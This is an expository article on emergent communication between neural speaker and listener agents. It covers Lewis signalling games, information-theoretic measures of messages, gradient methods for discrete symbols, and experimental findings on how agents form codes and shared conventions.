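# Discrete communication between cooperating neural agents and the effect of penalising message information

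## What is a referential game, and how is the information in a message measured?

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop to cooperate. In the usual set-up, one neural network, the speaker, sees something, such as a picture or a list of features, and sends a symbol from a finite set. A second network, the listener, receives the symbol and acts on it, and the two succeed or fail together. The symbols have no preassigned meanings. If training goes well, the pair ends up with a working code, and an observer can study which things each symbol covers and how much information passes between the agents.

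*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on such codes and describes a surge of work between 2016 and 2018, when researchers began using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to produce them. Some researchers hope to learn how human language could have started, while others want teams of machines that coordinate well, or machines whose messages a person could follow. Messages that people can follow have proved hard to achieve, because cooperation alone does not produce a code that resembles a human language. Peters and colleagues also argue that agents have no incentive to be concise unless communication carries a penalty, which is one reason to penalise message information during training.

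### Lewis's signalling game

The idea behind the referential game predates its use with neural networks. People who share a language can agree on what a new word will mean, but they can't have settled the first words that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this puzzle from Bertrand Russell to W. V. Quine, who asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" The philosopher David Lewis answered in *Convention* (1969) that a convention needs no agreement. It is a regularity that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. For example, local telephone calls in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes, and it became the habit there for the original caller to ring back. It would have worked almost as well if the other person had always rung back.

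Lewis then applied the idea to signals. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the simplest version of the rules. Nature picks a state of the world at random. The speaker observes the state and sends a signal. The listener observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get the same payoff if the listener chooses it and nothing otherwise. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well if both men had used it. The payoffs stay the same if the speaker and listener relabel the signals in the same way, and in that sense the meanings are pure convention.

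A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing alone. The signalling game has both good and bad equilibria. Suppose there are eight equally likely objects, and the players score a point whenever the listener names the right one. In the best equilibria, which Lewis called signalling systems, each object has its own word and the listener never errs. In the worst, called pooling, the speaker sends the same word for every object, and the listener ignores it and always names, say, the third object, so they score one time in eight. This is still an equilibrium because the speaker gains nothing by varying a word that the listener ignores, and the listener gains nothing by attending to a word that never varies. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, point out that such signals carry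 no information, because hearing one doesn't change the probability of any object.

Partial pooling lies in between. Suppose there are three objects and three words, and the speaker uses word A for both the first and the second object, and B and C interchangeably for the third. The listener guesses between the first two objects on hearing A and names the third on hearing B or C, so they succeed two times in three. They could fix this by reserving C for the second object, but if only the speaker changed, the listener would still answer "third" on hearing C.

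Whether learners get stuck in such places depends on the game. In one of Skyrms's models, the speaker has an urn for each state and the listener has an urn for each signal. The speaker draws a ball to choose a signal, the listener draws one to choose an act, and after a success each adds another ball of the same colour to that urn. With two states, two signals and two acts, this crude process provably reaches a signalling system with probability one. With three or more states, evolutionary models can end in partial pooling instead, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* studies these two outcomes.

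Pooling can also be the best choice. If there are three states and only two signals, no pair can be right more than two times in three, and Skyrms's simulated learners always reached that rate by splitting the states into two groups. Which states end up sharing a signal depends on the payoffs. When Skyrms varied how well each of two acts suited a middle state, the efficient code gave that state the same signal as the neighbour whose best act suited the middle state better.

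### Picking out a target and rebuilding it

In neural-network research, the task determines the payoffs, and two tasks dominate. A quick literature count in *ELCC* (2024), a collection of codes from many such experiments, found 43 papers that use minor variations of Lewis's game, with these two tasks as the major subtypes.

In a referential game, which many papers call a discrimination game, the listener sees the message and a set of candidates. One candidate is the target that the speaker saw, the rest are distractors, and the listener must pick the target. In a reconstruction game, the listener sees only the message and must produce the target itself. Training the two agents as a single network makes the reconstruction game an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it) with a discrete symbol in the middle.

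The difference determines what counts as a good code. Suppose the eight objects are rods of length 1 to 8 and the speaker has only two words. A sorted code uses one word for lengths 1 to 4 and the other for 5 to 8. A scrambled code uses one word for 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the other for 2, 3, 6 and 7.

Suppose a referential game has one distractor, which the experimenter draws at random without regard to the target. Under either code, the distractor shares the target's word half the time, and then the listener has to guess. Otherwise the listener is certain of the target. The success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ for both codes, the most that any two-word code can achieve.

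In a reconstruction game, the usual penalty is the squared distance between the listener's answer and the target, so the best answer to a word is the average of the targets it covers. Under the sorted code, the listener answers 2.5 or 6.5, with an average squared error of 1.25. Under the scrambled code, the average is 4.5 for both words, so the listener always answers 4.5 and the average squared error is 5.25, the same as with no message.

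Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random inputs. If nothing restricts what function the listener can learn, every optimal code for the reconstruction game is semantically consistent. An optimal code for the referential game need not be, and even randomly assigned messages can reach the best possible score. Their experiments on simple shapes and handwritten digits agreed with most of the theory, though trained agents differed from it in how much of the channel they used.

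The sorted code does better at reconstruction only when the score rewards near misses. Some reconstruction games score only whether the listener names exactly the right input, and there the sorted and scrambled codes tie again, at one in four. The tie in the referential game depends on how the experimenter picks distractors. If the distractor is always the next rod up or down, the scrambled code does better, because it separates four of the seven neighbouring pairs and the sorted code separates only one.

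### Counting bits

To compare codes across tasks, researchers use the quantities of Claude Shannon's information theory. Write $X$ for the object the speaker sees and $M$ for the message. The entropy of the messages is the average number of bits needed to identify which message the speaker sent:

$$H(M)=\sum_m p(m)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(m)}$$

A message that the speaker sends half the time contributes one bit of surprise when it arrives, and a message that the speaker sends an eighth of the time contributes three. Entropy averages these surprises. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing when one already knows another. For the object given the message, it is

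$$H(X\mid M)=\sum_m p(m)\sum_x p(x\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x\mid m)}$$

Mutual information is the drop from the first kind of uncertainty to the second, and it comes out the same from either end:

$$I(X;M)=H(X)-H(X\mid M)=H(M)-H(M\mid X)$$

With eight equally likely rods, $H(X)$ is 3 bits. The table gives four codes, each of which divides the rods into equal-sized groups of neighbours and uses one word per group.

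| Words in use | Rods per word | $H(M)$ | $H(X\mid M)$ | $I(X;M)$ | Listener names the exact rod | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | always | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 in 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 in 8 | 5.25 |

The columns for $H(M)$ and $I(X;M)$ agree in every row because the speaker is deterministic and always gives the same rod the same word. This makes $H(M\mid X)$ zero, so the second form of the equation reduces to $I(X;M)=H(M)$. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) use this identity in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. Their speakers choose symbols partly at random during some kinds of training, but at test time each one always sends its top choice, so the experimenters can calculate the mutual information by feeding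 in the inputs and counting the messages.

The identity fails for a speaker that chooses at random. Suppose the speaker sorts the rods into four pairs but has two synonyms for each pair and flips a coin to choose between them. It now uses eight words, so $H(M)$ is 3 bits. One of those bits comes from the coin flip, so $H(M\mid X)$ is 1 bit and the messages still carry 2 bits about the rods.

The last quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

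$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, and its value can depend on which distribution comes first. Before any message, the listener gives each rod a probability of 1/8. After a word from the four-word code, two rods have probability 1/2 each and the other six have probability zero. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 2 bits. The divergence of the old from the new is infinite, because six rods have positive probability under the old beliefs and zero under the new. Skyrms uses this divergence to measure the information in a single signal, which is how much the signal shifts the probabilities.

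Averaging this shift over all messages gives the mutual information. So does an average taken from the speaker's side:

$$I(X;M)=\sum_x p(x)\,D\big(p(m\mid x)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

The speaker's form compares the distribution of words the speaker uses for one rod with the distribution it uses overall. In the four-word code, the speaker uses a rod's word with probability 1 for that rod and 1/4 overall, so the divergence is again 2 bits. This form is more useful for training because the penalty can be computed separately for each input. In work on penalised communication, $I(X;M)$ is called the complexity of the code.

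None of these numbers depends on whether the listener interprets the messages correctly. If the speaker has a different word for each rod and the listener always chooses the next rod along, the messages carry 3 bits but the pair never wins. Skyrms makes this point about Lewis's game, and *Emergent Communication* (2022) expresses it mathematically by splitting the training objective into two terms. One measures whether each message refers to a unique input, and the other measures how well the listener's interpretation of the messages matches the speaker's. The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether the speaker groups the rods sensibly, since the sorted and scrambled two-word codes both carry exactly 1 bit.

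### When the listener already knows something

Suppose the listener gets a glimpse $Y$ of the target before the message arrives, enough to tell whether the rod is among 1 to 4 or among 5 to 8. Four possibilities remain, so $H(X\mid Y)$ is 2 bits, and a 2-bit message is now enough for perfect play. The speaker can use one word for rods 1 and 5, another for 2 and 6, a third for 3 and 7 and a fourth for 4 and 8. The listener then uses the glimpse to tell which rod of the pair is the target.

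The 2 bits have to be the ones the listener needs. The four-word code in the table, which pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, also carries 2 bits, but one of them identifies which end of the range the rod is from. The listener already knew that, so it still has to guess between two neighbours.

Fewer than 2 bits can't work. For any given glimpse, four rods are still possible and only the message can tell them apart. With a deterministic speaker and a listener that always succeeds, the quantities must therefore line up as

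$$H(X)\;\ge\;H(M)\;\ge\;H(M\mid Y)\;\ge\;H(X\mid Y)$$

which here puts the message entropy somewhere between 3 bits and 2. Kharitonov and colleagues built an experiment around this gap. The speaker sees an 8-bit number, the listener sees $k$ of its bits, and the speaker must supply at least $8-k$ bits, but is free to send all 8. Their trained agents mostly sent little more than the minimum.

### What a channel could carry and what agents send

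A one-symbol message from a vocabulary of $V$ symbols can carry at most $\log_2 V$ bits. A message of $L$ symbols can take $V^L$ forms and carry at most $L\log_2 V$ bits, so a ten-symbol vocabulary and five-symbol messages give 100,000 possible messages, or about 16.6 bits. Experimenters tend to set this capacity generously. Kharitonov and colleagues gave their agents 1,024 symbols, enough for 10 bits, in a number game whose inputs contain only 8 bits. In the reconstruction game of *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025), the possible messages deliberately far outnumber the combinations of features the speaker must describe, so limited capacity cannot explain whatever code appears.

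The number of symbols in use (the effective vocabulary) gives only an upper limit on the information the agents send. Suppose the speaker uses one word for rods 1 to 4, a second for 5 and 6, a third for 7 and a fourth for 8. Four words are in use, as in the table's second row, but the first accounts for half of all messages, so the entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 2.

An experimenter can make a code simpler in two ways. The first is to shrink the channel, which has no effect until the limit drops below what the agents were already sending. For example, cutting the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols to 8 would still leave room for a separate word for every rod. The second is to leave the channel wide and penalise $I(X;M)$, as in methods based on the information bottleneck (the principle of keeping as little about an input as possible while preserving what matters). This penalty affects the agents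 from the first bit, even when they have symbols to spare.

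## How do neural agents learn to use discrete symbols?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training measures the error at the output, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation runs backwards through the network and needs every step to respond smoothly to small changes.

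The symbol a speaker sends doesn't change smoothly with the probabilities it assigns. Suppose the speaker gives three symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and sends the most likely one. Raising the second probability to 0.31 changes nothing, because the speaker still sends the first symbol. If the second probability keeps rising, the message eventually switches to the second symbol all at once. The slope of the message with respect to the probabilities is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is undefined, so backpropagation stops at the message. Drawing the symbol at random has the same problem. The listener trains normally, since the message is just another input to it, but the speaker gets no signal about which weights to change.

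When a message is one symbol from a short vocabulary, training can try every symbol and weight each resulting error by the symbol's probability, which gives a smooth average. Sequences of symbols usually have too many possible combinations for this. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which makes about $10^{56}$ possible messages. Researchers therefore estimate the speaker's gradient.

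### Gumbel-Softmax: softening the choice

The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the hard choice during training with a blend of all the symbols. For each symbol $i$, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise, $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$. If the speaker adds this noise to the logarithm of each symbol's probability and picks the largest total, the result is an exact random draw from its probabilities. The randomness now comes from outside the network, so the only obstacle left is picking the largest total. A softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, takes its place:

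$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the blend comes to a single symbol. The table works through one draw.

| Symbol | $p$ | $\log p$ | Noise | Total | Share at $\tau=10$ | Share at $\tau=1$ | Share at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
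| Second | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.3 | −1.91 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The second symbol wins this draw although the first was more probable. Over many draws it would win 30% of the time.

A blend can carry far more information than a symbol because the listener can read the exact shares. At test time the speaker must send a single symbol, so the pair loses information it has learned to rely on. Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to 20% after this switch. They avoided the drop with a straight-through version, which sends the winning symbol alone, here (0, 1, 0), and uses the blend only for the backward calculation. Its gradient is biased because it is calculated for a message the speaker never sent. They found that after 400 updates this gradient was less than 90 degrees from the true gradient more than 99% of the time, which is close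 enough for training to make progress.

The original problem returns at very low temperatures. At $\tau=0.01$ in the example, the slope of the second symbol's share with respect to its own total is less than one millionth. Agents also tend to develop codes with lower entropy at lower temperatures.

### REINFORCE: learning from the score

REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, leaves the message discrete. The speaker draws a symbol, the pair plays, and training makes that symbol more or less likely depending on the loss $\mathcal{L}$. It works because of an identity:

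$$\nabla\sum_m p(m)\,\mathcal{L}(m)=\sum_m p(m)\,\mathcal{L}(m)\,\nabla\log p(m)$$

The right-hand side is an average over messages that the speaker actually sends, so training can estimate it by playing games. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose only the second of the three symbols leads the listener to the target, so the loss is 0 for that symbol and 1 for the others. The speaker computes a raw score for each symbol and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The true gradient with respect to the three scores is (0.15, −0.21, 0.06), so training should raise the second score. If the speaker sends the first symbol, the estimate is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). If it sends the third, the estimate is (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8). If it sends the second, the loss and the estimate are both zero, so the speaker learns nothing.

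Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the loss reduces the variance of the estimates. The usual baseline is the running average of recent losses, which here would be 0.7. A game with the right symbol then gives (0.35, −0.49, 0.14), exactly the true direction, and the variance summed over the three scores falls from 0.32 to 0.08. The average estimate stays correct because $\nabla\log p(m)$ averages to zero over the speaker's choices.

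Most researchers also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the speaker's probabilities spread out, so that it keeps trying different symbols instead of settling on one too early. Kharitonov and colleagues found that a small bonus was crucial for successful training and that a large one prevented communication.

In their REINFORCE set-up the listener's answer is a random draw too, so the listener also learns from a noisy score, although an ordinary gradient would do for it. The stochastic computation graph method removes this waste by minimising

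$$\mathcal{L}+\mathrm{sg}(\mathcal{L}-b)\,\log p(m)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that the backward calculation treats the bracket as a fixed number. The first term trains the listener by ordinary backpropagation. The second trains the speaker as REINFORCE does.

In Kharitonov and colleagues' number game, more than half of the training runs succeeded with either Gumbel-Softmax or the hybrid, compared with about 20% with REINFORCE. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the REINFORCE runs got credit only when all eight bits were right, while the others got a graded error for each bit. On a harder game with images of digits, only Gumbel-Softmax succeeded consistently, in about 80% of runs. Havrylov and Titov found that REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, but did better when messages were a single symbol.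 They suggest that when the task is that easy, an unbiased gradient estimate matters more than a less noisy one.

The methods also differ in what the speaker needs for training. Gumbel-Softmax sends the listener's gradient back into the speaker, as if the two were one network. With REINFORCE, the speaker needs only the score, which two separate agents could both observe.

### Vector quantisation: choosing from a codebook

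In vector quantisation, each symbol is a learned vector in a codebook. The speaker produces a vector $z$, finds the nearest codebook vector $e_w$, and sends that one. For the backward calculation, a straight-through gradient treats the replacement as if it had not happened and hands the gradient at $e_w$ to $z$ unchanged. This is only sensible if the two are close together, so two extra terms pull them towards each other:

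$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{game}}+\|\mathrm{sg}(z)-e_w\|^2+\beta\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}(e_w)\|^2$$

The middle term, the codebook loss, moves the codebook vector towards the speaker's output. The last term, the commitment loss, has weight $\beta$ and moves the output towards the codebook vector.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the codebook holds 1, 4 and 9, and the speaker's output is 3.2. The nearest entry is 4, so the listener receives 4. If the slope of the game's loss with respect to the received number is −0.5, the straight-through gradient on the output is also −0.5. With $\beta=0.25$, the commitment loss adds $0.25\times2\times(3.2-4)=-0.4$, for a total of −0.9. The gradient of the codebook loss on the entry is $2\times(4-3.2)=1.6$. A step of size 0.1 moves the output up to 3.29 and the entry down to 3.84, and leaves the entries at 1 and 9 unchanged. VQ-VIB combines a codebook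 like this with a penalty on complexity.

*VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used vector quantisation in a referential game, replacing the codebook loss with a moving average of the speaker's outputs. Its main idea was self-play, in which an agent first plays both roles, passing codebook vectors from its speaking part to its listening part so that gradients flow through both. The agent then plays with a separate agent, sending only the symbols, and REINFORCE adjusts its code. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and at test time the listener chose among 100 candidates. The table gives the listener's accuracy.

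| Training method | Artificial objects | Coloured shapes | Simple sprites | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 78% | 82% | 81% | 90% |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| Quantisation, no self-play | 28% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Quantisation, self-play by the speaker | 86% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Quantisation, self-play by both | 90% | 91% | 92% | 94% |

Quantisation without self-play was no better than REINFORCE on average and much worse on the artificial objects, which have four attributes with ten unrelated values each. Without self-play, the quantised speaker had to learn a codebook and a mapping from objects to symbols at the same time, from REINFORCE's noisy signal. Self-play did not help a Gumbel-Softmax speaker, so the gain seems to depend on both quantisation and self-play.

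A cruder kind of quantisation uses no codebook. In *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022), the speaker produces a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to one of a few levels, again with a straight-through gradient. Fifty numbers with two levels each were enough for almost perfect play in a game with artificial objects. The method beat Gumbel-Softmax by a wide margin, but its messages could also carry far more information. In the single-word version of the game, Gumbel-Softmax could send only 100 different messages, while a list of 100 numbers with ten levels each can take $10^{100}$ forms.

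### What the first vocabularies meant

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained some of the first deep networks to invent a vocabulary. In each game, a speaker and a listener saw the same two photographs, drawn from a set covering 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, in 20 broad categories. The speaker, which was also told which photograph was the target, sent one of 10 or 100 available symbols, and the listener had to pick the target. Both agents were trained with REINFORCE and rewarded only when the listener picked correctly.

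Every version succeeded in at least 99% of test games, but the number of symbols used varied widely. A speaker with a generic architecture used two symbols even when it had 100 available, while a speaker whose architecture compared the two images feature by feature used up to 58. To see whether symbols matched human concepts, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker used most for them and measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the majority category of their group. Purity reached 46% for the speaker with 58 symbols, 27 percentage points above chance.

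They then made the game harder by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, for example a Chihuahua to the speaker and a Boston terrier to the listener. Without shared pixels, the agents should have to communicate about concepts. Purity rose from 41% to 45% in the comparable version, but its advantage over chance fell from 23 points to 21, so there was only weak evidence that the symbols had become more conceptual.

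Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, reran both games with 100 random starting points each. They calculated how similar each pair of images was in the speaker's internal representation, in the listener's, and in the original image features, then correlated the three sets of similarities. When the agents learned to communicate in the same-image game, their similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the input. Images of the same kind of object became less similar. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

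The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the same-image game still succeeded 95% of the time, and agents trained on different images 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Noise contains no objects, so the agents must have been comparing low-level properties of the two images. The speaker's symbols also depended on how the target compared with the other image. When the researchers swapped which noise image was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This is consistent with the speakers that used only two symbols, because a speaker that sees both images can always win with a code like "the brighter one" and "the darker one". Purity above chance is compatible with this, since photographs of animals presumably share low-level features too.

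Hiding the distractors from the speaker rules out relative codes. Havrylov and Titov did this and made the listener choose among 128 photographs. Their agents' messages had some structure. In messages of up to five symbols, symbol 5747 in first position went with pictures of animals, and messages starting 5747, 5747, 7125 went with a particular type of bear. Order mattered, because 5747 in third position matched no recognisable category. But even this game doesn't force agents to use concepts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can succeed by hashing, which means turning low-level image content, perhaps even pixels, into a short code that identifies the picture.

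Human labels have a more direct effect. In another experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object, and purity rose to 70%. On new photographs, human participants who saw the speaker's word picked the right picture 68% of the time, even though few of the pictures showed anything the speaker had a name for. For example, all ten participants chose correctly when the speaker sent "dolphin" for a picture of the sea.

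### Why the referential game permits arbitrary codes

Ben Zion and colleagues proved that an optimal code for the referential game need not group similar inputs together, which gives a theoretical explanation for these results. They first derived the best possible listener for a given code and then worked out what the speaker could still improve.

In the reconstruction game, the listener answers each message $m$ with the average of the inputs that share it, so the remaining loss is the variance within each message's group, weighted by how often the speaker sends the message:

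$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X\mid m]$$

The total variance of the inputs is fixed, and it equals the variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Minimising the variance within groups therefore maximises the variance between their averages. A code is semantically consistent exactly when the variance between averages is above zero, so if the speaker can produce any consistent code, the optimal one must be consistent.

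In the referential game, the best listener spreads its guess evenly over the candidates that fit the message. The loss is then the logarithm of how many candidates fit, and with two candidates the average comes to

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

bits. Only the frequencies of the messages appear in this formula, not what they stand for. Any code that uses all its messages equally often is optimal, however it assigns them. The same holds with more candidates, as long as the experimenter draws the distractors independently.

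The two games can rank codes in opposite orders. The table adds a third code to the sorted and scrambled ones for the eight rods.

| Rods sharing the first word | Rods sharing the second word | Reconstruction loss (squared error) | Referential loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 6 | 7 and 8 | 2.25 | 0.625 |

A code for "short" and "very long" is sensible but lopsided, and the referential game scores it below the scrambled code.

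The proof measures similarity of meaning by distance in the input. Trained networks behave somewhat differently from the theory. On pictures of simple shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues found that the variance among inputs sharing a message was 48% below a random baseline after reconstruction training and 18% below after referential training. The referential codes were therefore not arbitrary, but they were much less consistent. The theory also predicts that referential agents will use as many messages as they can, but they used fewer than the reconstruction agents, about 252 against 307 on shapes and 402 against 2,524 on handwritten digits.

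However, when the reconstruction listener had to pick the shape closest to its answer from 41 candidates, it was right 32% of the time, against 62% for agents trained on the referential game. Changing the distractors can also improve the messages. Always drawing them from a different digit than the target made each message more likely to stand for a single digit and gave the largest gain in purity over the random baseline.

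### How ten agents come to share one vocabulary

A pair of agents only has to agree with each other. Agents in a larger group could succeed by learning everyone else's private code or by converging on a shared one. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied groups of ten agents that share no weights or gradients in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In each round, two random agents look at the same scene. One names an object in it with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100, and the other tries to point to it.

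Each agent uses the same networks to speak and listen. As a speaker, it scores each symbol by how much better the symbol fits the target than the other objects in the scene. REINFORCE then makes the symbol it sent more likely if the listener succeeded, and changes nothing if the listener failed. As a listener, the agent learns which object was the target. It also learns to imitate the speaker by becoming more likely to use the symbol it just heard for that scene.

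The researchers measure agreement by coherence, the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If eight of ten agents say one word and two say another, the coherence is $(8\times7+2\times1)/(10\times9)$, or 64%. The table shows results after two million interactions on colour patches, with three candidates, and on faces, with ten. "Symbols in use" is the number of symbols needed to cover 95% of what the agents say.

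| Group | Colours: success | Colours: coherence | Colours: symbols in use | Faces: success | Faces: coherence | Faces: symbols in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99% | 93% | 9 | 97% | 83% | 36 |
| No imitation | 100% | 76% | 21 | 99% | 68% | 77 |
| Scores ignore the other objects | 85% | 52% | 22 | 38% | 16% | 29 |
| Five only speak, five only listen | 97% | 6% | 30 | 89% | 14% | 62 |

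The fixed-role group shows that success doesn't require a common language. Each speaker developed its own vocabulary, and the listeners learned all five. Adding imitation to this group raised coherence on faces from 14% to only 19%. Swapping roles pushes agents towards a common language, because what an agent learns as a listener also changes how it speaks.

In a test on faces, raising the weight of imitation from 0.2 to 1 increased coherence to 87% but cut success to 89%. In a test on colours, a newcomer learned to understand a group's language in fewer than 5,000 interactions at the higher weight, compared with about 10,000 without imitation. The method also worked with 1,000 agents on everyday photographs, with 96% success and 92% coherence.

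The number of symbols the agents used barely depended on the number available. With vocabularies of 35 to 500 symbols, the groups playing with faces used 31 to 35, while the fixed-role speakers used anywhere from 30 to 64. The symbols corresponded to combinations of human concepts rather than single ones. One went with smiling, youth and blond hair, and another with men, grey hair and old age.

Agents can develop shared messages without a common reward. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave two agents different, fixed vision networks and had them exchange short sequences of symbols about the same photograph. The listener replaced its own sequence with the speaker's with a probability that depended on how well each sequence predicted what the listener saw. When the listener accepted everything,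 the sequences degenerated. The more the vision networks differed, the less the agents' messages agreed.

### How failures show

Some speakers leave much of their vocabulary unused. With a codebook, this can happen because an entry moves only when the speaker chooses it. In the earlier example, the entry at 9 never moves if no output lands nearest to it. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah deal with this by expiring stale entries. Their quantised speakers used all ten symbols in every test, while the REINFORCE speaker used 47% of them on the artificial objects.

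Unused symbols are a failure only if the task needs them. In one of Carmeli and colleagues' games, the listener had to sort customers' bank queries into 77 types, but a Gumbel-Softmax speaker produced 20 different messages, too few to tell all the types apart. A speaker can also use every symbol and still communicate poorly. The quantised speaker without self-play used all ten of its symbols on the artificial objects, but its listener was right 28% of the time.

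When agents pool, they send the same symbol for every input, so message entropy is zero and success is at chance. This happened when Toquebiau and colleagues added imitation to the agents whose scores ignore the other objects. Coherence would not reveal the problem, because agents that all send the same symbol agree perfectly.

A channel that the listener ignores is harder to spot, because the messages can look informative and the task can go well. In one condition of Kharitonov and colleagues' number game, the listener saw all eight bits and needed nothing from the speaker, but the speaker's messages still carried considerable information about the number. When the researchers shuffled the messages among the games, which destroyed any link between message and number, the listener did just as well as before.

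## Do agents keep messages simple when nothing penalises them?

None of the games so far penalises the speaker for sending too much information. Even so, the agents that Kharitonov and colleagues trained on their number game mostly sent little more than the information the listener lacked. The researchers also tested how widely this holds and what might cause it.

### The range open to a winning code

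As before, $X$ is the speaker's input, $M$ is the message and $Y$ is the listener's own input. $A$ is the listener's answer and $T$ is the correct answer. After training, both agents are deterministic, so $X$ determines $M$, and $M$ and $Y$ together determine $A$. The earlier bounds on message entropy then follow in three steps, in a form that applies to any task.

First, knowing $X$ settles $M$, so the joint entropy of the two is just $H(X)$. The same joint entropy equals $H(M)+H(X\mid M)$, and the second term can't be negative, so $H(X)\ge H(M)$. Second, learning $Y$ can't on average make anyone less certain about $M$, so $H(M)\ge H(M\mid Y)$. Third, for any fixed $Y$ the answer depends only on the message, and the first step applies again: $H(M\mid Y)\ge H(A\mid Y)$. If the pair nearly always wins, $A$ is nearly always $T$, and the chain is complete:

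$$H(X)\ge H(M)\ge H(M\mid Y)\ge H(A\mid Y)\approx H(T\mid Y)$$

A message can carry at most everything the speaker sees, and for the agents to win, it must carry at least the information the listener lacks. They can win with a code that carries any amount of information between these limits.

In the Guess Number game, the listener sees $k$ of the eight bits, so the speaker's messages must carry at least $8-k$ bits of information to solve the task and can carry at most 8. With $k=5$, for example, eight symbols are enough, one for each setting of the three hidden bits, and each symbol covers 32 numbers. The speaker's input does not depend on $k$, so any change in its messages with $k$ comes from training with the listener.

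The second game uses pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The listener sees only the message and must name the picture's class, which is the remainder when the two-digit number is divided by the number of classes (2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100). With ten classes, the answer is the right-hand digit, so the speaker could ignore the left half of the picture. To solve the task, the message must carry at least 1 bit for two classes and 6.6 bits for 100. With a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, it can carry at most 10 bits.

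### What the trained agents sent

In Guess Number, message entropy stayed close to $8-k$, rising with each extra bit hidden from the listener. This held for Gumbel-Softmax, REINFORCE and the hybrid of REINFORCE and backpropagation. In the image game, where only Gumbel-Softmax trained reliably, entropy followed the number of classes and stayed well below 10 bits. The speaker seems to have classified the image and sent the label, although it could have sent a fuller description for the listener to classify.

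Runs with a lower Gumbel-Softmax temperature, which brings the training messages closer to single symbols, consistently ended nearer the floor in both games. Results in Guess Number were similar with vocabularies of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 symbols. Messages of several symbols also stayed close to the floor, though less so when there were more possible messages.

This result might have been due to a weak listener, because a listener that can't compute anything needs the speaker to send the finished answer. The researchers therefore gave the image listener two more layers. Entropy still followed the floor and was slightly higher in three of the seven conditions.

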